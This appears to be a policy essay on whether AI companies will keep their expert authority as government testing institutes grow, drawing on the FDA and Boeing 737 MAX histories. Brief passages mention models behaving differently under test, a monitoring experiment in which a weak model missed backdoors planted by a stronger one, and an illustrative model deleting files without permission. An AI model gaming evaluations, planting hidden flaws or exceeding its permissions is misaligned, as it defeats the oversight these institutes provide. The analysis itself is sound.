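# Will AI developers remain the leading experts on their own systems as governments build technical capacity?

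## What expert authority is and what AI developers' authority rests on

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold the models and the records of how they trained them, and they employ many of the people who could build more. Governments, courts and the public often rely on these companies' own accounts of what the systems can do and how safe they are. Since 2023 several states have set up public bodies to test the models themselves, and people disagree about how this will affect the companies' standing as the leading experts on their own products. Some expect governments to catch up. Others expect the companies to get further ahead as training becomes more expensive and more secret. Still others think the outcome depends less on knowledge than on who gives whom access, and on what politicians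 do with what they learn.

Two of the public bodies matter most. The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025; the AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests leading models both before and after their release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the former US AI Safety Institute and sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in its press release announcing the change from the old institute to the new centre, gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. (It became CAISSI in autumn 2026; CAISI serves here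 for the body under all its names.)

### Authority, power and persuasion

Suppose an AI company tells a minister that its new model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon, and she lets the release go ahead. The company had authority over her if she reasoned that it must know its own model and accepted the claim without checking further. It did not if she agreed because her ministry runs on the company's software and she feared losing it, or because her own scientists went through the company's test results line by line and agreed with them.

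The philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguished authority from both force and persuasion by argument. Krisch (2017) builds on this distinction in *Liquid authority in global governance*. He argues that people who defer to an authority are free to act otherwise, which rules out open coercion. They also give up some of their own judgement, because they go along with a message based on who is speaking, without first checking that it is right. Krisch contrasts this with the older command model, in which authority means the right to issue binding orders. An AI company has no authority over a ministry under the command model, but it may have a good deal under the deference model, and the amount can vary by ministry or subject.

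In *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, the opening chapter of a 2002 book, Hall and Biersteker define authority more broadly than Arendt does. They distinguish it from mere power by its legitimacy, which rests on consent that may come from persuasion, trust or apathy, but not coercion. Arendt's definition, which excludes persuasion, suits the case of AI better, because officials persuaded by evidence must have been able to weigh it, and government testing institutes exist to supply that ability. But apathy can also sustain developers' authority, since a government may keep deferring to them simply because nobody in it has had time to look.

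People and organizations have expert authority when others believe and follow them because they are thought to know better, whether or not they do. Fried's essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, addresses a broader matter, describing how governments and frontier developers compete to set the rules for access to the models and control over them. A company could lose that competition completely and still be the one everyone consults about what a model can do.

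### How companies come to have it

International relations scholars took up private authority in the 1990s, when firms were visibly doing work that textbooks assigned to states. *Private Authority and International Affairs* (Cutler, Haufler and Porter, 1999) examined how far companies were beginning to replace governments in "governing" parts of international life. Buthe's review, *Governance through Private Authority?*, lists bond ratings, telecommunications standards and political risk insurance among the cases. An E-International Relations essay that draws on Cutler argues that private regimes exist where public bodies lack the expertise and technical capacity to run their own. If this applies to AI, companies would lose their authority once governments acquired the expertise.

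The comparison is imperfect because a rating agency judges other people's debts, while an AI developer judges its own product. Anyone who defers to the developer is therefore deferring to an interested party. Governments also help to create private authority. Hall and Biersteker point out that when leaders say global market forces leave them no choice, they give the market authority by saying so. A minister who announces that only the companies understand AI helps to create the companies' authority in much the same way.

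Avant, Finnemore and Sell (2010), in *Who governs the globe?*, count corporations among the "global governors", the actors who try to set rules and solve problems across borders. The book distinguishes five sources of authority: institutional position, delegation by others, expertise, principles and capacity, which is roughly a reputation for getting things done. AI developers draw on at least expertise and capacity. People listen to developers because developers know how the models were made and because the models work. Pinto (2013), reviewing the book, suggests that these are sources of influence rather than authority, with much less reach than a state has. He has a point if authority means the right to command, since a state can ban a product and a developer cannot compel a state to permit it. But the distinction matters less here than whether officials act on a company's statement without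 checking it, which they can do whether the company has authority or only influence.

Sending (2017), in *Recognition and liquid authority*, argues that authority exists in the relation between actors. He cites the view of Avant and her co-editors that recognition by others creates authority, but faults them for still treating it as a property of the actor who holds it. He adds that those at the top of a field often set the standards by which everyone in it seeks recognition. On this view, the staff of a testing institute could learn a great deal and still leave the companies to decide what counts as knowledge, because they would be grading models against danger thresholds that the companies wrote, using tests of a kind that the companies devised.

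### Why knowledge and deference can move separately

The knowledge gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its systems and what a government can establish for itself. Governments can try to narrow it by building technical capacity, meaning the staff, money, computing power and access that let a public body test models and judge claims about them. Deference is how far decision makers act on the word of whoever knows more, and it may not depend only on the size of the gap.

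The most direct evidence on that assumption comes from outside AI. *The heart of bureaucratic power* (Liese, Herold and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of policy units in the ministries of 121 countries about nine international bodies, including the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In 362 returned questionnaires, officials rated on a seven-point scale how far they had considered a body's advice because they regarded it as an expert whose advice needed no further examination. The strongest predictor of this expert authority was the belief that the body was effective against global problems. A one-standard-deviation increase in that belief was associated with a 0.53-standard-deviation increase in expert authority, or 0.36 after controlling for coercion, outside pressure and agreement with national policy. The corresponding figures for freedom from ideological bias were 0.12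 and 0.14. Whether officials thought the body favoured particular countries made no detectable difference.

Knowledge gaps did matter in the full sample, since officials from countries with fewer resources deferred more. But this link disappeared for bodies with strong coercive powers, for officials who felt pressure from others to follow the advice, and for advice that conflicted with national preferences.

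These results should be discounted somewhat when applied to AI companies. Liese and colleagues measured the knowledge gap by national income, which is a crude proxy for what a particular office can check. The same officials rated both impact and authority, so general goodwill towards the World Bank could have raised both scores. AI companies, unlike the World Bank, also sell officials a product whose safety they vouch for. Still, the pattern agrees with the chapter *A Theory of Private Authority*, which holds that expertise wins consent because it lets experts provide benefits to others. If something similar is true of AI, a testing institute could close much of the knowledge gap while ministers kept consulting the company whose models their departments use and like. A scandal could also end that deference quickly, even if the gap didn't narrow.

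### What a developer knows

"What the company knows" covers several kinds of knowledge, which an outsider would have to acquire in different ways. The examples below are invented.

| Layer of knowledge | Example | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | The model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, but explains it inside a short story | The model, and time to test it |
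| Its internals | A certain pattern of activity appears in the network when the model writes something false | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and tools for interpreting them |
| How the company trained it | The training data contained questions that testers later put to the model | Training records |
| How the company uses it inside | An unreleased model has been writing code for its successor since March | Usage logs, or staff willing to talk |
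| What went wrong | During an internal trial the model deleted files that it had no permission to touch | Incident reports |
| What comes next | The next training run will use ten times as much computing power | The company's plans, or its contracts for chips and electricity |

The first two layers depend on skill, so an able outsider with enough time and the right access can discover things about a model that the company missed. In the other four, the company knows because it was there. Scientific talent in government cannot replace a training log, which officials get by asking for it, bargaining or passing a law. This is especially true of internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, because there may be no public product for anyone else to examine.

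Developers' knowledge of their own systems is also incomplete. Engineers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Governments have some of the relevant knowledge. The U.S. Department of Commerce has CAISI coordinate with the Departments of Defense and Energy and with the intelligence agencies, whose staff know things about weapons that companies are not allowed to look up. Judging whether a model's answer would help a weapons programme can require knowledge of both the model and weapons, and on that question the government may know more than the developer in some respects.

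### What an evaluation can establish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute, for example, studies how much AI systems can assist with cyberattacks and how well safety features prevent misuse.

A positive result is strong evidence, because a model that breaks into a practice network can break into networks of that sort. A negative result is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the testers may have worded their instructions badly, allowed too few attempts, given the model poor tools or left its safeguards switched on. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. A measured capability is therefore best read as the minimum the model can do.

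Tests of safeguards can miss a success rate that is low per attempt but produces many successes across public use. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get forbidden help from a model and every one fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate just under 1%. Across a million similar attempts by the public, that rate would produce almost 10,000 successes. This estimate also depends on the testers' attempts resembling those of real attackers, and testers can only guess whether they do.

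An evaluation also applies to only one version of a model, in one configuration. It can support or contradict a company's statement about the model's behaviour, but it provides almost no evidence about past incidents or future training runs.

### A worked illustration: checking a claim while the gap grows

A government needs to know only enough to tell whether a given claim is true, not everything that a developer knows. The figures here are invented, and "points" stand for useful knowledge about a company's models.

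| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's knowledge | 40 | 70 | 120 |
| Government's knowledge | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Absolute gap | 30 | 45 | 70 |
| Government's knowledge as a share of the developer's | 25% | 36% | 42% |
| Can the government check claim A (needs 30)? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the government check claim B (needs 90)? | No | No | No |

Claim A is "our safeguards block requests for attack code", and claim B is "nothing in our training taught the model to hide its mistakes". The company and the government both learn more every year. The gap between them more than doubles if measured by subtraction but narrows if measured as a ratio, so a reader can draw opposite conclusions from the same table about whether it is closing. For claim A, the gap no longer matters by Year 3, because the government can then check for itself whether the company is right.

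A government can check a developer's claim whenever it knows at least as much as that claim requires, however much more the developer knows. If the developer learns faster than the government, the gap in their knowledge widens, but that alone does not take away the government's ability to check.

It can do so indirectly, by building models that are harder to test. If checking claim A required 60 points instead of 30 by Year 3, the government would still fall short, even though it knew five times as much as when it started. Whether the government can check a claim depends on whether *G* reaches *T*, and *T* changes with the technology.

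One weakness of the illustration is that it combines all the layers of knowledge into a single number. The government could earn 500 points by testing how models behave and still not have seen the training records that claim B is about.

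## The case that governments will close the gap

A week before hosting the first international summit on AI safety as Britain's prime minister, Sunak (2023) complained in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies building it. He said that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework", that they were racing each other, and that they did not always understand what their models might become capable of. He also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reported that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them. Nobody outside could verify the results, which would be a problem even if every company were honest.

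Two years earlier, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they do inflation. Clark worked at Anthropic, so the idea did not come only from the industry's critics. They wanted governments to do the core of the work themselves, partly to depend less on outsiders and partly to train public servants who could advise other departments. Otherwise, they predicted, the information gap between government and industry would widen, and companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their interests.

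The American arguments of 2026 came after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that the federal government had been largely unprepared. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. IFP wanted Congress and the administration to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, up from about $15 million. In August IFP applied the same reasoning to claims that companies were close to automating AI research, saying that policymakers could not properly judge these claims from the companies' private studies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposed a government-sponsored laboratory that could recruit from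 the same pool as industry and stay independent of commercial interests.

### What the argument assumes

Most of this writing is advice about what governments ought to do. The view that companies should not evaluate themselves is a judgement about incentives, and it would be just as sound if no government ever hired a tester. To forecast that governments will catch up, one must also accept five empirical premises and assume that governments will pay for the work.

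| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Checking a claim takes less than building a model | The important checks come to need as much computing power as training does, or records that only the builder has |
| A public tester sees several companies' models, while each company sees mainly its own | Companies refuse access, or show testers weaker versions than they use themselves |
| States hold secret knowledge of weapons and threats | The worst dangers lie in fields where governments have no secrets, or the agencies that hold the secrets do not share them with testers |
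| Staff carry knowledge from companies into government | More experts leave government than join it, or their knowledge goes out of date too quickly |
| AI tools make testing cheaper | Models become harder to test faster than the tools improve |

The premise about cost is well supported, at least for claims about how a model behaves. The Federation of American Scientists says that creating an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while experiments on existing models need computing power worth millions a year. IFP similarly puts computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million of the $84 million, so most of the money for testing goes to people. Secure facilities cost more. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, IAPS summarises a proposal for a larger CAISI with its own high-security computing, which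 would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. That is as much as some training runs cost, although one such centre could test every company's models.

IFP also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates. This looks optimistic. When the AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Once every new model scores near 100%, a test no longer shows which ones are more dangerous, and somebody has to write a harder one.

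Governments have successfully compared different companies' products before. Whittlestone and Clark point to face recognition, where researchers in 2018 audited systems from five companies and found that they worked less well for some skin types and genders. A year later CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested more than a hundred systems from a range of companies and found significant demographic disparities. These tests let the agency compare each product's error rate with the others', which a vendor testing only its own product could not do. The UK government expected its institute to have a similar advantage in AI, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what companies tell each other.

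A disagreement in 2026 shows why it is useful to compare models from several companies. According to IFP, Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its Mythos models had accelerated AI progress, while Epoch AI, a research group that scores many companies' models, saw no recent acceleration as of August. The two may have measured different things, but a government that had only Anthropic's figures would not have known about the discrepancy. Epoch is not a government body, though, and any company can buy access to its rivals' released products. A public institute can add a comparison of several companies' unreleased models, but only with their permission.

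Governments have classified knowledge that companies cannot simply buy. The UK government argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. But this advantage is narrow, since knowing about weapons does little to help testers tell whether a model hides its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that much security testing needs no classified information.

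Secrecy can also make a government's findings less credible. A US executive order of June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes federally funded research centres as assessors because they do not rely on developers' money.

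Hiring staff from AI companies is a less reliable way for governments to close the gap. Someone who leaves a company for a public institute brings knowledge that may not be written down, such as which tests the company trusts and where its models tend to fail. But the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, and the Federation of American Scientists says that senior researchers in industry earn at least five times the cap for most government workers. The Federation adds that many top researchers have been looking for university posts, at drastically lower salaries, for more research freedom. A public laboratory that let its staff publish might therefore attract some of them. People also move from government to companies, and a tester who left industry two years ago may not know the methods companies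 use now.

The saving from AI tools is the most speculative of the five. IFP notes that evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out, for example, whether it failed a question or the question was flawed. AI models could do much of that reading, if testers could trust them to. In an experiment that Redwood Research, a safety research group, set up for the 2023 summit, a weaker model checked code written by a stronger one for security holes that the stronger model had planted on purpose. The weaker model missed them about half the time. Those models are long out of date and the set-up was simplified, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools. But a government would also have to use a weaker model to check a stronger one whenever developers kept their best models for internal use.

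Even if all five premises hold, someone has to act on the results. Whittlestone and Clark themselves warned of a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* finds that CAISI has published several model evaluations, but that the public record does not yet show how agencies use them.

### The Food and Drug Administration, 1938 to 1962

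Governments have caught up with an industry before. The best-documented example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces its rise in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*.

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture as an elixir. More than a hundred people died. The FDA could legally seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

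Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the FDA an application describing the drug's ingredients, how it was made and the results of safety tests. The company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, though the agency could extend that period.

The companies still ran the tests, but they now sent their reports to one office. The same small staff of doctors and pharmacologists read applications from rival firms and could learn which kinds of study tended to mislead. The applications also gave the agency a reason to employ such people. According to Carpenter, officials used what they learned to tell companies how to test, and during the 1950s they were already considering whether a drug worked, although the statute mentioned only safety. They could hardly avoid doing so, because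 how much risk is acceptable in a medicine depends on how much good it does.

One result was what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the ability to define the terms a field thinks in, such as what counts as an adequate test. AI companies now have some of this power through the danger thresholds they write. The FDA gradually took it over from drug companies, and Carpenter attributes much of that shift to the agency's reputation, meaning what audiences such as doctors, scientists, politicians and the companies believed about its abilities and purposes. A company that expected the FDA to spot a weak study had good reason to run a better one, even if the agency would have missed the flaws.

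In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, and each new submission restarted the 60-day review period. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took the drug. She asked the company about the nerve damage, and later about the drug's safety in pregnancy. She was still waiting for satisfactory answers in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Thousands of children were affected worldwide, but few in the United States, where most of the exposure came from samples that Merrell had sent to more than a thousand doctors in a loosely supervised trial.

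Kelsey knew enough about thalidomide to see that Merrell's evidence did not support its claim. That was sufficient, even though she knew no more about the drug than Merrell did, because the law put the burden of proof on the company. If she had needed to prove the drug dangerous, she would have had to discover something its makers had missed. The 1938 Act therefore increased what the agency knew (*G* in the earlier illustration) and reduced how much it needed to know (*T*).

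Newspapers made Kelsey famous in the summer of 1962, and that October Congress passed amendments that required companies to show, through well-controlled studies, that a new drug worked. A company now had to wait for the FDA's approval and could no longer sell a drug just because the agency hadn't objected. The agency also gained more control over trials on people. Carpenter thinks the amendments largely wrote into law what the agency's reviewers had already begun to do. The process had taken 24 years, far longer than an AI model stays on the market.

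### The power to refuse

The main difference between the FDA and the AI institutes is that Kelsey could keep a product off the market. The UK government said at the outset that its AI Safety Institute would not be responsible for release decisions, and the institute called its own work a "secondary check". CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities.

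Drug companies sent the FDA their evidence because they could not sell without doing so. An AI company that gives testers access voluntarily can decide what to show them, and can withdraw access. The burden of proof also shifts to the institute. If it finds a company's safety evidence thin but has not itself shown that the model is dangerous, the company can still release the model. An institute that can't refuse approval also has fewer chances to earn the kind of public reputation the FDA earned by refusing to approve thalidomide.

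Outsiders without legal power can still change what companies do. IBM updated its face recognition system to reduce bias after the 2018 audit. The auditors could not force IBM to act, but they could examine the product without its consent because it was already on sale, and they could demonstrate the fault in public. Evaluators with a classified finding about an unreleased model have neither advantage.

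The British plan also reversed the FDA's order by putting expertise before law. Sunak asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The FDA had employed pharmacologists before 1938, but it acquired much of its expertise by reading what the law made companies send. Sunak seems to have expected the law to follow. Bracknell News reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* that he said at the end of the summit that binding requirements would probably be needed. The FDA's history is good evidence that a government can catch up under such requirements, but much weaker evidence that it can do so while companies remain free to withhold their records and release their models regardless.

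## The case that the gap will widen

People who expect the gap to widen believe that some knowledge comes only from training large models, so governments and universities that do not train them cannot acquire it, however able their staff. Companies also have growing reasons to keep what they learn secret. If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, the companies that own the best ones may learn faster than anyone meant to oversee them.

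### What training teaches

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published an early version of this argument in *Science* in 2023. According to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT IDE, the research group two of them belonged to, industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that modern AI research needs.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail what a research group misses if it cannot train large models. Training one requires splitting the work across many processors, often with custom software, and having engineers to handle hardware failures during the run. Universities seldom have such engineers, because doctoral students in machine learning tend to work alone or in small teams. People probably learn much of this skill by doing the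 work, so a group that does not train one generation of models starts the next one further behind.

That paper's data end in 2022 and are now mostly out of date, but the imbalance has lasted. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry made nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while a typical academic researcher had access to about four of the chips used to train them. Money is only part of the problem. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that breakthroughs increasingly depend on private data that universities cannot get on comparable terms.

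Most of this evidence is about universities, which have less money than governments. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations, with generous support from government-sponsored laboratories, had trained a good share of the large models built outside industry. A state that decides to pay can therefore gain expertise by training large models, though few have decided to.

The weakness of universities still matters to governments, which might otherwise turn to them for testers and independent advice. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale computing can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced ones. The paper also describes how the companies extend their lead, as better models attract customers whose payments fund more computing power. A public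 institute doesn't gain this kind of funding by doing good work.

### Secrecy and internal use

A company that explains how it trained a model helps its rivals copy the model. In a sample of 94 conference papers presenting new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that industry-only teams were about 32 percentage points less likely than academic teams to release their code, though the sample is small and old. Companies also have reasons to publish, such as attracting recruits and impressing investors, but when they publish for those reasons they can leave out whatever would embarrass them.

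Security gives developers another reason to keep their methods secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions the danger that a foreign state might steal a company's most advanced model and its training methods. This reason should grow stronger as models improve and become more worth stealing. But a company that hides its methods from rivals and spies could still show them to a government tester with a security clearance, if it trusted the tester or the law required it.

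Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their best models internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. Selling access brings in money but also lets competitors study the model, so a company that thought it was close to a decisive lead might keep the model to itself. The public evidence for this was thin when they wrote, and it showed companies delaying releases rather than withholding their best models for good. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

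Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that governments have very little information about models used only inside the company. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors look for its faults. None of this happens with a model that only employees use. The internal version may also lack the public version's safeguards and have permission to change the company's own code, so tests of the public version can miss what the internal one would do. A regulator could ask about such a model only if it knew the model existed. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

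Recent state laws only partly address this gap. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws cover internal use but require summaries of the risks, not the underlying test data. The summaries are quarterly, and neither law defines which changes to a model require an earlier update. A company could change a model the day after filing, and the state might not learn of it for three months unless the change caused an incident serious enough to report.

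### When AI does the research

Companies already use AI systems to write code and run experiments. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. Stix and colleagues speculate about a much later stage, in which a company goes from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions.

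A company that automates research can use its model to build a better model, and then use that one to build the next. A testing institute can also use AI, but testing does not produce a better model to test with, so the institute has to wait until a company gives it access to one.

Faster research could also make test results become outdated sooner. Suppose an institute receives a model on the day a company starts using it, and needs two months to test it. The findings are current for six months if the company replaces the model after eight, but are already out of date when they arrive if the company replaces it after two. At that pace, the institute might never be able to check a claim about the model in use, even if its staff became more skilled every year.

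Outsiders struggle to judge whether research is speeding up this much. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), everyone from a frontier company reported regular internal discussions of AI systems improving AI, while academics were generally more sceptical. One participant said that people inside the companies had watched the arguments against rapid progress turn out false year after year. Sceptics replied that the companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Participants at the companies also acknowledged that strong believers are more likely to join them. An official listening to both sides cannot easily tell whether company researchers are more confident because they have seen more, or because they were believers when they joined and have a financial interest in the companies' success.

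### Know-how and knowledge of risk

Knowing how to build a model is different from knowing what harm it could do. A company that learns to train models at half the cost widens the gap in know-how, but it may learn nothing about whether those models would help someone make a nerve agent. A chemist with access to the models could investigate that without knowing how to train them.

Outsiders learned a lot in this way about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Training models of that size was already too expensive for many university projects, but Google published the weights. Researchers then studied BERT so intensively that the work became known as BERTology. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 papers at one leading conference in 2021 that investigated or experimented with BERT.

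Companies may also fail to look for risks. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that customers cannot easily judge how dangerous a model is, so they do not reward a company for making a safer one, and a company that stops to test may lose ground to a faster rival. Stix and colleagues suspect that developers discover some of what their internal models can do by using them and running into failures. If so, a company can get much better at building models while its understanding of their dangers lags.

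Still, testers need some know-how to find risks, since a model given poor tools can look weaker than it is. If newer models take more skill to test, the knowledge needed to check a claim (*T* in the earlier illustration) rises along with the developer's know-how.

A growing gap in know-how therefore need not mean a growing gap in knowledge of risk. Outsiders can keep up on many dangers if they have the model, enough time and the skill to test it. They are much more likely to fall behind on dangers that arise during training or internal use, because skill at testing cannot replace the company's records of those activities.

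### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal power that the AI institutes lack, but it still knew too little about an aircraft it approved. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

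The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, because they know the product and the agency has limited staff. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, Boeing chose and managed the roughly 1,500 employees who acted for the FAA, and they dealt with the agency's experts through Boeing managers. Whereas FDA staff in the 1950s read the results of drug companies' tests themselves, Boeing's employees both produced the evidence and approved much of it on the FAA's behalf.

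The FAA intended to hand over routine work and concentrate on designs that were new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself but later delegated those too.

To choose which tasks to keep, the FAA had to know which parts of the design were new, and it relied partly on Boeing to tell it. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved the plan.

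Boeing also knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he considered the result catastrophic. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency, because no rule required them to. The FAA could have understood the result without Boeing's skill at designing aircraft if it had heard about the test or run one like it.

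Delegation also reduced the FAA's expertise. A review team commissioned by the FAA after the crashes counted 24 FAA engineers in the office overseeing Boeing, only six of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new and with little relevant experience. The team found that the office's engineers might have been unable to judge whether the 737 MAX met the rules, because they had taken too little part in the work. Engineers learn to judge designs by working through them, so the FAA's engineers learned less when it delegated that work. An agency with fewer people able to do such work then has more reason to delegate it.

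The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2015 that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors rather than faults that could bring down an aircraft. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, unions representing its engineers and other staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60%. The unions thought audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

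The case against delegation is somewhat weaker than the House Transportation Committee's report suggests. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, although the figures for tasks and engineers come from investigations outside Congress. Understaffing would have weakened the FAA even if it had delegated less. Heavy delegation had also coincided with an excellent safety record, with one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018. That record may have made it harder to see that the agency was losing expertise.

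### What the 2020 reforms took back

As recently as 2018, Congress directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. At the end of 2020 it passed a reform law that repealed those provisions, as Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. According to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*, the law also barred the FAA from delegating the approval of key safety features, though manufacturers could still approve less critical work.

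| | Before the 2005 programme | Under the programme | After the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the engineers acting for the FAA | The FAA | Boeing | The FAA |
| How they communicated with the FAA | Through a regular contact at the agency | Mostly through Boeing managers | With help from FAA safety advisers |
| What protected their independence | One engineer recalled that they would lose their livelihood if they did not judge as the FAA would | Not enough: 39% of respondents to a Boeing survey in 2016 perceived undue pressure | The law forbids interference with their work |

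Under another measure listed in AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, teams of specialists from the FAA and other federal agencies now help review new technology and unusual designs that manufacturers submit. This gives government engineers practice on the parts of an aircraft where they most need it.

Rebuilding expertise takes longer than changing the law. An independent panel that the law required was still finding problems in 2024, when it made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* reports that the agency agreed with all of them.

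The reforms are good evidence that a government can at least partly reverse this kind of decline. But Congress could return certification work to the FAA because the agency had done it before and still had the legal authority. CAISI and UK AISI have never had the job of approving models, so they have no such work to take back and no veteran staff who learned by doing it.

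## The case that access and political choice matter more than capacity

In 2020, Congress took certification work back from Boeing by changing the law, without first employing better aircraft designers than Boeing's. On a third view of AI developers' authority, based on cases like this one, law and politics matter more than technical capacity in settling whose expertise counts. If so, developers could keep their authority even after governments learn to test models well, because nobody has to act on the tests. They could also lose it while they still know far more than any government, if lawmakers stop taking their word.

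### How the Environmental Protection Agency lost and regained standing

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, examined this problem in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about scientific advisers at the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In a later summary of her work, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she argues that political institutions authorise expert knowledge, and so influence who produces it and who accepts it. Nobody can say in advance where science ends and policy begins, so advisers and officials settle that boundary as they work.

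From the early 1970s, American laws required the EPA to prevent harm before anyone could prove it. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) describes how the agency judged whether a chemical caused cancer. Officials often had to rely on animal tests, and they needed assumptions to estimate the risk to people at low doses from results in rats at high doses. In 1972 they set out seven principles for doing this to justify withdrawing approval for the pesticide DDT. Court challenges by pesticide makers then forced the agency to explain more of its reasoning. It had seventeen principles by 1975, and by 1985 the White House science office had written thirty-one for federal agencies in general.

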